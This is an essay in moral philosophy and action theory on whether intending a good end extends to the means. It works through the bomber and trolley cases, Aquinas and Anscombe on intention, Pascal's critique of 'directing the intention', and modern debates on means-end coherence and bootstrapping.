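# Whether an Intention to Achieve a Good End Extends to the Means Used

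## Ends, means, side effects and the question they raise

The ethics of means and ends deals with people who pursue a good end by bad means. Philosophers usually introduce it with two bomber pilots on the same side of a just war. The terror bomber bombs civilians because he expects their deaths to break the enemy's morale and bring about a surrender. The tactical bomber bombs a munitions factory because its loss will weaken the enemy's army. He is as certain as the terror bomber that his raid will kill civilians nearby, and it will kill the same number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is a common view that terror bombing is wrong and tactical bombing is permissible. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, questions how common it is, because he tested for this intuition experimentally and found no evidence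 of it.

The example has a basis in fact. In June 1940 British orders still required bomber crews to identify a target and aim at it. By November, as Di Nucci recounts, Bomber Command's instruction was to aim at the center of a city, and the aiming points were residential districts rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Philosophers have since tidied the case up. Jonathan Bennett, in his lectures of 1980, held the number of deaths and their probability equal. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, put a school next to the factory, and Di Nucci prefers that version because civilians near a munitions plant may well be munitions workers, whose immunity from attack is controversial. (Both writers call the tactical bomber "strategic", a confusing name, since some authors use it for terror bombing.)

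McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, removes the remaining outward difference between the tactical bomber and the terror bomber. Both pilots make the same movements and bomb the same military facility beside a children's hospital, and the explosion destroys both buildings. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber wants to destroy the hospital and hits the facility only because that is the best way to set off a large enough explosion.

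### What the pilots intend

An *end* is what an agent acts to bring about, and for both pilots that is victory. A *means* is what an agent does or brings about because it serves the end. Means usually form a chain. The terror bomber drops bombs to kill civilians, kills civilians to frighten the survivors, and frightens the survivors to get a surrender. The tactical bomber drops bombs to destroy a factory and destroys the factory to weaken the enemy's army. Civilian deaths are not part of this second chain. They are a *side effect*, a result the agent foresees but does not bring about for the sake of the end. A side effect is not necessarily small or excusable, and whether a result is a side effect depends on the agent's plan. In McMahan's version, the children's deaths are a means for the terror bomber and a side effect for the tactical bomber, while the enemy's military loss is the purpose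 of the tactical bomber's raid and incidental to the terror bomber's.

*Intention* is aiming at something, whether as an end or as a means, while *foresight* is merely expecting it. Both pilots foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, draws the same distinction with terms from Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian. Ends and means are objects of "direct" intention, and consequences that the agent only foresees are objects of "oblique" intention. In Foot's example, a minister may raise the level of education while expecting, on the basis of statistics, more suicides as a result, and nobody supposes that the minister is aiming at suicides.

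A person can intend a means without liking it. In Foot's example, someone who confines dangerous people for everyone else's safety may regret the confinement and still intend it. Similarly, a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the loss of the leg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses amputation to make the point that a harm is not wrong simply because someone intends it as a means, which readers of the bomber case easily miss.

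The difference between the two attitudes shows when events don't go as predicted. Suppose the civilians have fled overnight. The tactical bomber flies on, probably relieved. The terror bomber has lost his reason for going and must find other civilians to bomb. *Intention* in this sense involves a kind of pursuit. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* describes it as a double relation, in which the agent both seeks and causes an intended effect but only causes a side effect. Ordinary speech is looser about what counts as intentional. Bratman holds that the tactical bomber does not intend to kill the children, but he declines to deny, in a sentence Di Nucci quotes, that the bomber kills them intentionally.

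The same terms apply to two other cases. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. In the first, a bystander can throw a switch and divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the second, the bystander is on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which will kill him and save the five.

In Foot's original story, the driver of a tram must choose where to steer. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch. Thomson thought at the time that the bystander may throw the switch, and many people agree. But everyone she asked about the footbridge case said that pushing the heavy man would be wrong. His body is what stops the trolley, whereas the person on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five would survive even if he were not there.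 Foot notes that in real life he might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and survive, and that the driver would not then climb down and kill him.

A means can include more than the movement of the agent's hands. Thomson varies the footbridge case so that the man is leaning on a low handrail and the agent need only wobble it. Wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody if it causes no harm. But the plan works only if the wobble topples the man onto the track, so Thomson counts toppling him among the agent's means, along with everything else the agent must do by wobbling the rail to make the trolley threaten the one instead of the five.

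### A question about minds and a question about acts

The bombers raise a psychological question, whether intending an end includes intending the means to it, and a moral question, whether a verdict on the act must take into account the means as well as the end. The two are easily confused, but a person can answer them differently. Suppose the terror bomber joined the air force in January, intending to help win the war, and heard of the plan to bomb civilians only in June, when he adopted it. Someone reviewing his record may answer no to the first question, since in January he had no idea how his side would win and so did not intend to kill civilians. The same reviewer may answer yes to the second, insisting that any verdict on the June raid must take the killing into account.

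In the passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces, Bratman accepts as common sense that one bomber intends the deaths and the other merely expects them. He is interested in the psychology of this difference, and remarks that a person can recognize it without supposing that it bears much moral weight.

Hardly anyone would judge the terror raid by the victory alone. A *means-inclusive evaluation* is any method of moral judgment that assesses both the end and the steps taken to reach it. Adding up all the good and bad results is one such method, because the sum includes the dead civilians. But the sum is the same for the tactical bomber if the deaths and the military gain are the same. To tell the pilots apart, a method must also give weight to the fact that the deaths served the terror bomber's plan. The best-known method that does this is the *doctrine of double effect*,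 which holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though the same harm would be wrong as a means to it. Traditional statements of the doctrine list four conditions that must be met for the harm to be permissible.

### The act and the person who does it

An act is *permissible* when it is not morally wrong to do. A permissible act need not be obligatory. Everyone Thomson asked about the driver said that he may turn the trolley, but only some said that he must, and others felt a certain discomfort at the idea. The victim of a permissible act can also still have a complaint. Thomson thinks there is some reason to hold that the bystander infringes a right of the person he kills, and that he may still throw the switch.

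Whether an act is permissible is also a separate question from whether the person who does it deserves praise or blame, or has a good character. A tactical bomber might enjoy the thought of dead children, even though their deaths do nothing for his plan and he would have flown the same raid without them. A terror bomber might be sick with remorse before he takes off. These feelings bear on each man's character, but it takes further argument to show that they bear on whether either raid is permissible.

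A pair of cases from Foot shows that the wrongness of an act and the wickedness of the agent need not depend on whether the agent intends a death or only foresees it. In the first case, which is real, merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. In the second, which Foot imagines, unemployed gravediggers sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths, while the merchants could protest that nobody's death was part of their plan. Morality and law would call both groups murderers, and Foot points out that supporters of double effect need not find the merchants any less wicked. Selling the oil was wrong in both cases because earning a living cannot justify causing innocent deaths, whether they are intended or only foreseen. Supporters of the doctrine claim only that the distinction *sometimes* affects what is permissible.

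Philosophers dispute whether an agent's intention can affect the permissibility of an act. McMahan defines the claim that it can as the view that, for a wide range of acts, a wrongful intention can make an act impermissible even though the same movements, with the same consequences, would be permissible if the agent had an acceptable intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of this view, including T. M. Scanlon, still use intention to assess how an agent deliberated. On their view, a terror bomber's intention can explain what is morally faulty in his reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act wrong.

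### Means that an agent chose and means that an agent learned

Both bombers considered what would follow from a raid and chose the raid for that reason. Their means are *chosen means*, which an agent adopts because he judges that they will serve his end. Even if that judgment is false and the bombing hardens the enemy's morale, the civilian deaths were still the means the terror bomber chose.

Much of what people do to get what they want is instead a *learned means*, a way of acting that became established because it had served an end or earned reward, whether or not the agent ever judged that it would. A shop assistant who sold more whenever she exaggerated may come to exaggerate habitually, without ever thinking that exaggeration sells. People can acquire learned means through habit and reinforcement, and machines can acquire them through training.

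Learning theory draws a related distinction between two ways of selecting an action. *Planned control* selects actions by predicting their results. Researchers call it model-based because it relies on an internal model of the surroundings. *Habitual control*, which they call model-free, selects actions by the value they acquired through past reward, without predicting their results. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, illustrate the difference with the journey home from work. If something unexpectedly blocks the usual road, a traveler using planned control can work out another route at once. A traveler with only habitual control would have to try the other roads and learn each one's value from experience.

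Since the two kinds of control often favor the same action, an experimenter needs a situation in which they favor different ones. In Lockwood and colleagues' task, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual colored zone about 70 percent of the time and to the other zone about 30 percent of the time. A further choice inside the zone then led either to an electric shock, for the participant or for a stranger, or to no shock. If a picture led to the unusual zone and a shock followed, a participant using habitual control would switch pictures, because the choice had ended in a shock. A participant using planned control would choose the same picture again, because it normally leads away from the zone where the shock occurred. The 36 participants in the final analysis made 9,792 choices, and their pattern of staying and switching showed a mixture of the two kinds of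 control.

The distinction between planned and habitual control concerns how an agent selects an action now, while the distinction between chosen and learned means concerns how the agent acquired the means. Either kind of control can therefore go with either kind of means. A commuter who picked her route from a map ten years ago and now drives it without thinking is using a chosen means under habitual control. The shop assistant may never have chosen to exaggerate. If the terror bomber were asked why he killed civilians, an honest answer would mention the surrender he expected. The shop assistant may have no answer of that kind, although exaggerating has served her end for years.

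## Whether willing the end and willing the means are one act

The terror bomber chose to kill civilians as his means, but he might still say that he willed only the victory, and that the killing was simply what victory took. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, examined how willing an end is related to willing a means in his *Summa Theologiae*, chiefly in question 12 of the first half of its second part, *Of Intention*. Nearly seven centuries later, Anscombe (1957) reached a similar view in *Intention* by studying what people do rather than what happens in their wills. Both accounts make it hard for the bomber to deny that he willed the killing.

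### Medicine for the sake of health

In question 12, article 4 of the *Summa*, Aquinas considers whether intending an end is the same act as willing the means. As in every article, he begins with arguments against his own answer, and here all three conclude that the two acts are different. The first uses an example from Augustine, who wrote that wanting to see a window is one act and wanting to see the passersby through it is another. The second is that acts differ when their objects differ, and an end and a means are different objects. The third is that willing a means is called "choice", and choice is not the same as intention.

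Aquinas opposes these arguments with a comparison to motion. A body moving to a place passes through the space in between in the same movement, and he likens the means to that space.

Aquinas himself answers that there may be one act or two, depending on why the person wills the means. Suppose a man wants to be healthy and also wants a certain syrup because he likes the taste. He performs two acts of will, and either could occur without the other. But a man who says "I wish to take medicine for the sake of health" expresses only one, because health is his reason for wanting the medicine. Aquinas compares this to sight, since a single act of seeing includes both a color and the light that makes it visible. He also compares it to reasoning. People can think about a principle and a conclusion separately, but when they accept the conclusion because of the principle, they perform one act of the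 intellect.

This also answers the first two arguments. Augustine was writing about someone who wants to see the window and wants to see the passersby, each for its own sake, as a visitor to a church might look at a stained-glass window. A person who goes to the window to see who is outside wants to look through it only in order to see them. In the second argument, the man wants the medicine only for the sake of his health, so to that extent his will has one object, even though medicine and health are different things.

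The comparisons illustrate the view but do little to prove it. A skeptic could reply that one attitude can explain another and still be separate from it. A woman who believes the street is wet because she believes it is raining seems to have two beliefs. But whether there is one act or two hardly matters to the bomber's case. Even if wanting health and wanting medicine for the sake of health are two acts, the man with the medicine performs both. He cannot take medicine for the sake of his health without willing to take it, and that is enough to reject the bomber's denial.

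The terror bomber also cannot claim that people intend only their final goal. Aquinas writes that in a movement from A to C through B, B is the end of the first part of the movement, though not of the whole, and a person can intend either. Someone who mixes a medicine to restore a patient's health intends the mixing and the health at the same time. In the bomber's plan, the deaths of civilians are the intermediate end, B.

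The argument applies only to what a person wills for the sake of the end. If the medicine makes the man drowsy, and the drowsiness does nothing to cure him, his wish for health gives him no reason to want to be drowsy. The tactical bomber can accept everything Aquinas says in this article and still maintain that he does not intend the deaths near the factory.

### Intending an end before settling the means

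In his reply to the third argument, Aquinas compares choice and intention to the way up and the way down a slope, which are the same slope described from different starting points. The will's movement is called "choice" when it is described as a movement to the means for the sake of the end, and "intention" when it is described as a movement to the end by way of the means. As a sign that the two differ, he adds that a person can intend an end without having determined the means.

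That remark restricts the whole doctrine, because if a person can intend an end with no particular means in view, then intending the end does not always include intending the means he eventually uses. Aquinas had already explained why in article 3 of question 8, *The Objects of the Will*. People want an end for itself, but they want a means, considered as a means, only for the sake of the end. So a person can will an end without willing a means to it, but cannot will something as a means without willing the end it serves. The comparison is again with sight, since one can see light without seeing color, but not color without light. Aquinas's example is a man who first wants health, then deliberates about how to recover it, and only then wants to send for a doctor. In carrying out a plan, the end depends on the means instead, and a person can use the means without reaching the end, as when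 the man takes every dose and never gets well.

In Question 12, Aquinas distinguishes simply wanting health, which he calls volition, from intending it, which is wanting to get it by means of something else. On this definition, a person who intends an end already intends to use some means, but no particular one. The man may therefore already intend health before he thinks of the doctor. A patient who has resolved to get well intends to have some treatment. If his doctor later proposes buying a kidney from a desperate stranger, that does not mean the patient intended to buy one all along.

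The unity of end and means therefore holds only for means that a person has already adopted. That is why the pilot who joined up in January did not intend to kill civilians until he adopted the plan in June. Discovering in June that nothing else could win the war would not have been enough to give him that intention, because he could have refused to fly. (Whether he could then coherently go on intending victory is a question about rationality, which Aquinas's count of acts does not settle.)

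### The man at the pump

Anscombe came to the subject through her opposition to Oxford's 1956 proposal to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her pamphlet, from which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints long passages, she argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. The following year, after she had criticized Oxford moral philosophy on the radio, the philosopher Patrick Nowell-Smith wrote to *The Listener* to ask whether Truman's act was the signing of an order, the killing of many Japanese, or the saving of Japanese and other lives. If it was only the signing, he argued, there was nothing to condemn. If it included the deaths that followed, he saw no reason to leave out the lives saved. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues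 that Anscombe's *Intention* was her answer to this kind of question, and notes that she was giving the lectures that became the book during the same term.

In section 23 Anscombe describes a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can no longer be cured. Party chiefs live in the house with their immediate families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner calculates that if the people in the house die, good men will come to power and govern well, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, his shadow makes what looks like a face on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what this man is doing.

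All these descriptions of him are true, so she needs a way to pick out those under which he acts intentionally. Her test is the question "Why?", meant as a request for a reason for acting. A person can reject the question by saying that he did not know he was doing the thing. Someone may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, so it is no use asking him why he is sawing Smith's plank. If the man at the pump has not noticed the rhythm, he is not making it intentionally, even though the same movements produce it and pump the water.

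When he has an answer, it often gives a further description of what he is doing. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, pumping because he is replenishing the water supply, and replenishing it to poison the people in the house. Anscombe calls this the A–D order, from A, moving his arm, to D, poisoning the inhabitants. Each description after A states an intention with which he does the thing before it, and D states an intention with which he does all the rest. If someone asks him why he is poisoning them, he will talk about the good men who are to take power. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that answers of this kind can go beyond anything happening now to the future. They then express the intention with which the person acts, but no longer describe what he is doing.

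Anscombe holds that the four descriptions belong to one action. Because the man's hand is on the handle and the source is poisoned, moving his arm *is* poisoning the household, not a separate act that comes first. In *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2009) gives a more ordinary example, in which his typing is also his preparing a handout for class. He explains that, on Anscombe's view, we can speak of one intention in such an action, or of several that correspond to its descriptions. Speaks also finds it hard to say what counts as the surrounding circumstances that turn one description into another. In section 24, Anscombe raises a related difficulty about when the man poisons the inhabitants, since they have not yet drunk the water when he moves his arm.

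Anscombe's view resembles Aquinas's, but where he finds one movement of the will, she finds one action whose descriptions are ordered as means to end. This order does not depend on the man thinking through the steps as he takes them. Later philosophers turned her remarks into an "identity thesis", according to which a person's act of moving his arm and his act of poisoning are the same entity. Wiseman argues that Anscombe never held this thesis, and cites her comment that she had always balked at the question of what the identical entities are supposed to be.

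The pumping case helps with Nowell-Smith's challenge. In reply to him, Anscombe imagined an act that is at once sending chocolates through the post, poisoning your aunt, and securing a legacy. A person who does this to get the money acts intentionally under all three descriptions, and neither of the other two makes the poisoning unintentional. Truman's supporters could likewise be right that he meant to save lives, and he would still have intended the killing if the killing was how he meant to do it. To condemn him, Anscombe needs the further premise that murder is wrong whatever else the act achieves. Someone who judges acts by their results could accept the entire A–D order and still approve of what the man at the pump did.

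### Directing the intention

The opposing view is that an agent can confine his intention to the good end even while he uses the bad means. A notorious version appears in the *Provincial Letters*, which the French philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote in 1656 and 1657 against the moral theology of the Jesuits. His targets were casuists, writers who worked out how general moral rules apply to particular cases, often for priests hearing confessions. In the seventh letter, a fictional Jesuit explains the method of "directing the intention", by which Jesuits who cannot keep people from a forbidden act teach them to do it for a permitted purpose. A gentleman struck in the face may not kill for revenge, but he may direct his intention to defending his honor and draw his sword. Permission to kill in defense of honor and property is "extended even to priests and monks", according to the table of contents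 in Project Gutenberg's English edition. Pascal also cites the opinion that a son may wish for his father's death, provided he wants the inheritance and bears his father no ill will.

A defender of the method might appeal to Aquinas, who allows that a person can will an end considered in itself. The gentleman may sincerely value his honor in this way, and that would be a separate act of will from killing for its sake. But if he kills *in order to* defend his honor, he still wills the killing for the sake of the honor, even if he also values honor in itself. The method has at most replaced one end with another. That may be a real change, because people can come to act from different motives, and it may improve his character a little. But the killing is a means to the new end, just as it was to the old one. The same is true of the son, who wants his father dead as the way to the money.

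Anscombe argues against the idea that a person can withdraw his intention from what he is doing by an inner declaration. In section 25 of *Intention*, she denies that a man can determine his intentions just by what he says they are. In section 27, she considers whether some interior act might determine them instead. Speaks reconstructs her argument as follows. Suppose that forming an intention consists in saying certain words to oneself, such as "I hereby intend to be honest". A person could say those words to himself as a joke and have no such intention, so the intention is not the saying of the words. *Intention and Wrongdoing*, a book in defense of double effect, contrasts her account with a false conception of intention that she calls "Cartesian psychology", after René Descartes.

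Feser (2025) illustrates her complaint with an employee who helps his boss embezzle from their company and says that he intended only to avoid losing his job. This is sophistry, as the "Why?" question shows. He is altering the accounts to help the boss take the money, and he is helping in order to keep his own job. His answer is true, but it is the last in a series, and helping to embezzle is an earlier step.

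Anscombe, however, accepts a very similar answer from the man at the pump. In section 25 she changes the case so that he knows the water is poisoned but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". She says this reply falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional. If it is true, he is pumping intentionally but poisoning the household only knowingly. He and the employee both say that they were only looking after their jobs, but they differ in what they are being paid or kept on for. The boss wants help with the embezzlement, and the employee keeps his job by giving it. The pumper earns his wages by delivering water, and would earn the same if the water were clean. He is still not innocent, and neither were Foot's oil merchants.

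The test still depends on the agent's answers, and Speaks raises an objection to this that he thinks Anscombe cannot answer. People who deceive themselves act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why they act. The employee may have convinced himself that the embezzlement is no part of what he is doing, and he will then answer "Why?" sincerely but wrongly. The objection counts against using self-knowledge to define intentional action. It is a much weaker defense of the directing of intention, because a man does not change his intention by being mistaken about it.

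His conduct can also show that he has misdescribed his intention. According to section 22, nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while granting that the first will not bring the second about. Suppose the employee learns that his boss no longer wants the accounts altered, and the hired pumper learns that the poison has washed out of the well. The employee will stop, because altering the accounts now does nothing for his job. The pumper will go on pumping. The accomplice in the original story, given the same news as the pumper, will either stop or look for more poison.

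### Whether Pascal was fair

Pascal was writing for one side in a bitter dispute. An introduction to his *Pensées* describes the eighteen letters, published under the name Louis de Montalte, as an attack on Jesuit morality and a defense of the Jansenists, an austere Catholic movement, against the charge of heresy. The Jesuit who explains the method is a comic figure who proudly recites opinions that Pascal selected to appall his readers. These opinions are poor evidence of what confessors ordinarily told penitents. But Pascal did not claim that every casuist was lax. The contents list for his fifth letter mentions two sorts of Jesuits, "a great many lax and some severe".

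The Jesuits also accused Pascal of misquoting. He had taken the case of the gentleman and the blow from Leonardus Lessius, a Flemish Jesuit, and they said that Lessius was reporting another theologian's opinion and did not allow people to act on it. Pascal replied in his thirteenth letter that Lessius accepted the opinion in theory, and that theory leads easily to practice. Pascal thereby conceded much of their point, since a writer who does not permit a killing in practice has not taught anyone to commit it. But Pascal did not invent the lax opinions. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned sixty-five propositions in moral theology, including the claim that a son may desire his father's death for the sake of a rich inheritance. Rome was not trying to please Pascal, whose *Provincial Letters* it had placed on its Index of forbidden books in 1657.

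The casuists also had a better idea than the one Pascal ridiculed. In discussing self-defense, Aquinas distinguishes a person who means to save his own life from one who means to kill, and a priest might reasonably tell an angry man that he may protect himself but may not take revenge. Following that advice would change what the man does, because if he is only protecting himself, he will use no more force than he needs and will stop when his attacker backs away. The gentleman in the seventh letter runs his enemy through in either case and changes only how he describes the act to himself.

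## What follows when the only means to a good end is wrong

Suppose the pilot who joined up in January becomes convinced in June that his side can win only by bombing civilians. He still intends to win, but he refuses to bomb them. On Aquinas's account he has not yet intended a massacre, but he intends an end while refusing what he believes is the only means to it. Philosophers of practical rationality have tried to say exactly what is wrong with this. Their answer matters for ethics because a careless version of it implies that the pilot ought to drop the bombs.

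### Kant's principle

The classic statement is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant writes that whoever wills an end also wills the means to it, if the means is indispensable and in the person's power, and if reason has decisive influence on what he does. The last condition allows for weakness, since people often will an end and shrink from the necessary means. Kant regards the principle as analytic, or true by virtue of the concepts in it, because to will something is to think of it as an effect one will cause, and this already includes the thought of using means.

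The principle needs the further condition that willing an end commits someone to the means only if he knows there is no other way to achieve it. In Kant's example from geometry, one must draw two arcs from the ends of a line to bisect it exactly. It takes mathematics to discover this, and someone who has never learned it can will to bisect the line without willing to draw any arcs. His ignorance is not a fault in his will.

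Later writers usually speak of belief instead of knowledge, because a person's attitudes can conflict even when his beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who intends to drink a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. She arguably has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, but her attitudes fit together if she intends to. Similarly, the pilot's belief that only bombing will win the war puts pressure on him in June, whether or not it is true.

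None of this amounts to moral approval of the means. Kant says that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth to the extent that each achieves its purpose. "We can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim", he writes, whereas nobody escapes a moral duty by ceasing to want something.

Some philosophers find this neutrality disturbing. G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso whose end is to kill someone and who therefore seems committed to the means. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012) examines how Christine Korsgaard, an influential interpreter of Kant, tries to avoid this result. Korsgaard traces both the principle about means and the moral law to one source, the rational agent's capacity to make laws for himself, so a Mafioso who reasoned properly would have to abandon the killing.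 Kong objects that this confuses two kinds of norm and weakens moral reasoning's authority to criticize a plan from outside. Kant's example of the poisoner favors Kong, since the poisoner may understand doses correctly.

### Two forms of means-end coherence

The modern successor to Kant's principle is *means-end coherence*. People violate this requirement when they intend an end and believe that intending a certain means is necessary for it, but do not intend that means. The belief must be about *intending* the means. A dentist may believe that she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, because it will occur whether she intends it or not. She does have to intend to use her instruments.

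*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) quotes a case that John Broome adapted from Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with a dose of morphine that she believes will be fatal. She also intends to admit a new patient, but the hospital is full, and she believes she can do so only by killing an existing patient. Yet she can coherently intend both without intending to kill anyone, because the morphine will free a bed anyway. Broome therefore includes two beliefs in his requirement. Rationality requires of a person that, if she intends an end, believes that it will not come about without a certain means, and believes that the means will not come about unless she now intends it, then she intends the means.

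The word "requires" can go in either of two places. Let I(E) mean intending the end E, I(M) intending the means M, B believing that one will achieve E only if one intends M, and R "rationality requires that".

*Wide scope:* R [if I(E) and B, then I(M)]

*Narrow scope:* if I(E) and B, then R [I(M)]

In the wide-scope form, which Broome and Michael Bratman favor, the requirement covers the whole conditional. As Way points out in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, a person violates it only by intending E and believing that M is necessary for E without intending M. She can comply by intending M, giving up E, or ceasing to believe that M is necessary. In the narrow-scope form, a person who has that intention and belief can comply only by intending M.

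The narrow form seems to justify too much, as an example with a bad end shows. Imagine a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. He meets both conditions of the narrow form, which therefore implies that rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it, and he has made this true merely by intending to stay in power. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Bratman was the first to raise it as an objection.

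The wide-scope form does not imply that the ruler is required to kill. Deriving that requirement would take a further rule: if rationality requires "if p, then q", and p is true, then rationality requires q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, philosophers widely reject that rule. The ruler must make his attitudes coherent, but he can do so by retiring.

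Supporters of the narrow form have two replies. One is to weaken it. *Instrumental Mythology*, by Schroeder, sets out a version in which a person who has an end has only *a reason* to take the means. The ruler then has some reason to kill his rival and far stronger reasons not to. If even that sounds false, Schroeder's explanation is that people normally mention a reason only when it is weighty, so a true remark about a weak reason seems wrong to them. Way answers that the weaker version no longer explains what is wrong with incoherence. People constantly and properly fail to do things that they have some reason to do, but someone who intends to ride a rollercoaster, believes that he must stand in line for it, and does not intend to stand in line has gone wrong somewhere.

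The other reply is to keep the narrow form and deny that people ought to do what rationality requires. Niko Kolodny takes bootstrapping as evidence that requirements of coherence don't in themselves give people reasons to comply. Rationality may then require the ruler, given his other attitudes, to intend the killing, even if it is not true that he ought to. This removes the absurdity but leaves open why anyone should care about being coherent. Bratman answers that coherence is part of governing oneself, which people have reason to do for its own sake.

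The wide-scope form also has difficulties. One is that it treats all ways of becoming coherent alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls symmetry. The pilot could comply by talking himself into believing that dropping leaflets will win the war, which would be wishful thinking. Wide-scope theorists can say that he has broken a separate rule about what people may base their beliefs on.

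Kieran Setiya raised a more serious difficulty about people who cannot give up an end. In Way's version, a smoker is psychologically unable to drop his intention to smoke, so he can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to take the necessary means to whatever he ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy cigarettes. By the same reasoning, a ruler obsessed with power ought to intend to kill his rival. Way tries to block this inference by arguing that the reason to be coherent is simply that the means is necessary for the end, and that reasons of this type do not pass from ends to means. His solution is controversial, but some solution must be right, because the ruler's obsession does not make it true that he ought to intend murder.

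### A good end and a murder

Unlike the ruler, the agent in another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases has a good end. A fellow of a college wants to improve its policy, but any change takes a unanimous vote, and one old don resists every change. Suppose she intends the reform and comes to believe that she will get it only if she intends to kill him.

She can restore coherence by deciding to kill the don, by giving up the reform, or, if the evidence allows, by concluding that he may relent. She cannot coherently go on intending the reform while believing that it takes a murder and intending no murder. Means-end coherence gives her no ground for preferring the murder to giving up. If she later pleads that she had to kill him because she was committed to the reform, she is right that she had to change something, but wrong that she had to decide on murder. The ground for giving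 up is that murder is wrong, which is not part of the coherence requirement. Way makes the general point in *Instrumental Rationality* that if the means to one of your ends would be wicked, you ought not to take it.

She may lose less than she fears by giving up the intention. She can still wish for the reform, argue for it and vote for it, and she may even keep it as a goal. Someone might believe that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbor's car, but refuse to steal it and set off by bicycle because he sees a very small chance of making it. He does not seem irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he then aims to arrive on time but does not intend to.

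### Whether the end supplies a reason for the means

The value of the reform might still give the fellow *some* reason to kill the don, even if other reasons heavily outweigh it. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White denies that reasons for taking the means come from the intention to achieve the end. Carla's firm intention to destroy Ralph's reputation, for example, gives her no reason to spread malicious rumors about him. White's deeper argument is that people ought to decide on an end partly by considering what they would have to do to achieve it. If deciding on the end created reasons for doing those things, the decision would help to justify itself.

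The natural alternative is that the reasons to take the means come from the value of the end, regardless of what anyone intends. White thinks this is nearly right. But suppose a man could spend the afternoon with his friend Gilly, north across the river, or at an exhibition to the south, and he chooses the exhibition. Crossing the river would now be pointless, even though visiting Gilly would have been worthwhile and requires crossing it. Some philosophers explain this by treating his plans as predictions of what he will do. Since he is not going to Gilly's, crossing is unlikely to help him get there. White objects that this brings back a milder form of bootstrapping. A man who had picked the worse of two ends could have stronger reasons to take the means to it than to take the means to the better one, just because he is more likely to follow through.

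White's own proposal is that if a person has a reason to achieve an end, and a certain act is necessary for it, then he has a reason to do that act *in order to* achieve the end. The man has a reason to walk north in order to visit Gilly, but no reason simply to walk north. The proposal also explains what is wrong with a familiar kind of excuse. A man skips a protest that he had strong moral reasons to join, and points out that he could not have both gone and visited his mother in the hospital. This is true, but he spent the day at home watching *Seinfeld*. His mother's illness could have justified skipping the protest in order to visit her, but he did not visit her.

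On White's view, an end helps to justify a means only when the agent takes the means for the sake of that end. An end can meet this condition and still fail to justify the means, as when the terror bomber acts for the sake of victory or the fellow kills the don for the sake of the reform. White adds in a note that when morality rules out a means, the reason for taking it may lose all its force rather than be outweighed. This seems to describe the college case better, since a decent person who noticed that the don's death would carry the vote would not count that in favor of killing him.

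### From a forbidden means to a forbidden pursuit

Coherence leaves the fellow with a choice between murder and giving up. The following argument is meant to settle it:

1. Achieving the end E requires the means M.
2. M is impermissible.
3. Whatever a permissible act requires is permissible.
4. Therefore, pursuing E is impermissible.

As it stands, the conclusion about pursuing E goes further than the premises, which concern only *achieving* it. The fellow could pursue her reform for years with pamphlets and committee papers, without killing anyone. But if she believes that the reform requires a murder and still intends the reform, rather than merely hoping for it, she is either incoherent or on her way to intending the murder. So "pursuing" should mean acting with the intention of bringing E about.

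Much depends on the premise that whatever a permissible act requires is permissible. It is plausible on its face. It would be strange to tell a visitor that she may go to the top of a tower but may not climb the stairs, when there is no other way up. The premise also follows from a principle known as Ought Necessity, according to which a person who ought to do something ought to do whatever is necessary for it. If the reform cannot happen without the murder, then the fellow cannot refrain from the murder without also forgoing the reform. Forgoing the reform is therefore necessary for something that she ought to do, and so she ought to forgo it. (Here "necessary" has to cover unavoidable conditions as well as steps toward a goal.)

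Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known counterexample to Ought Necessity in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to review it, which requires accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, and the editor would have done better to ask somebody else. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought to decline. If they are right, accepting and writing is permissible even though it requires accepting, which is impermissible, so the premise about what permissible acts require is false.

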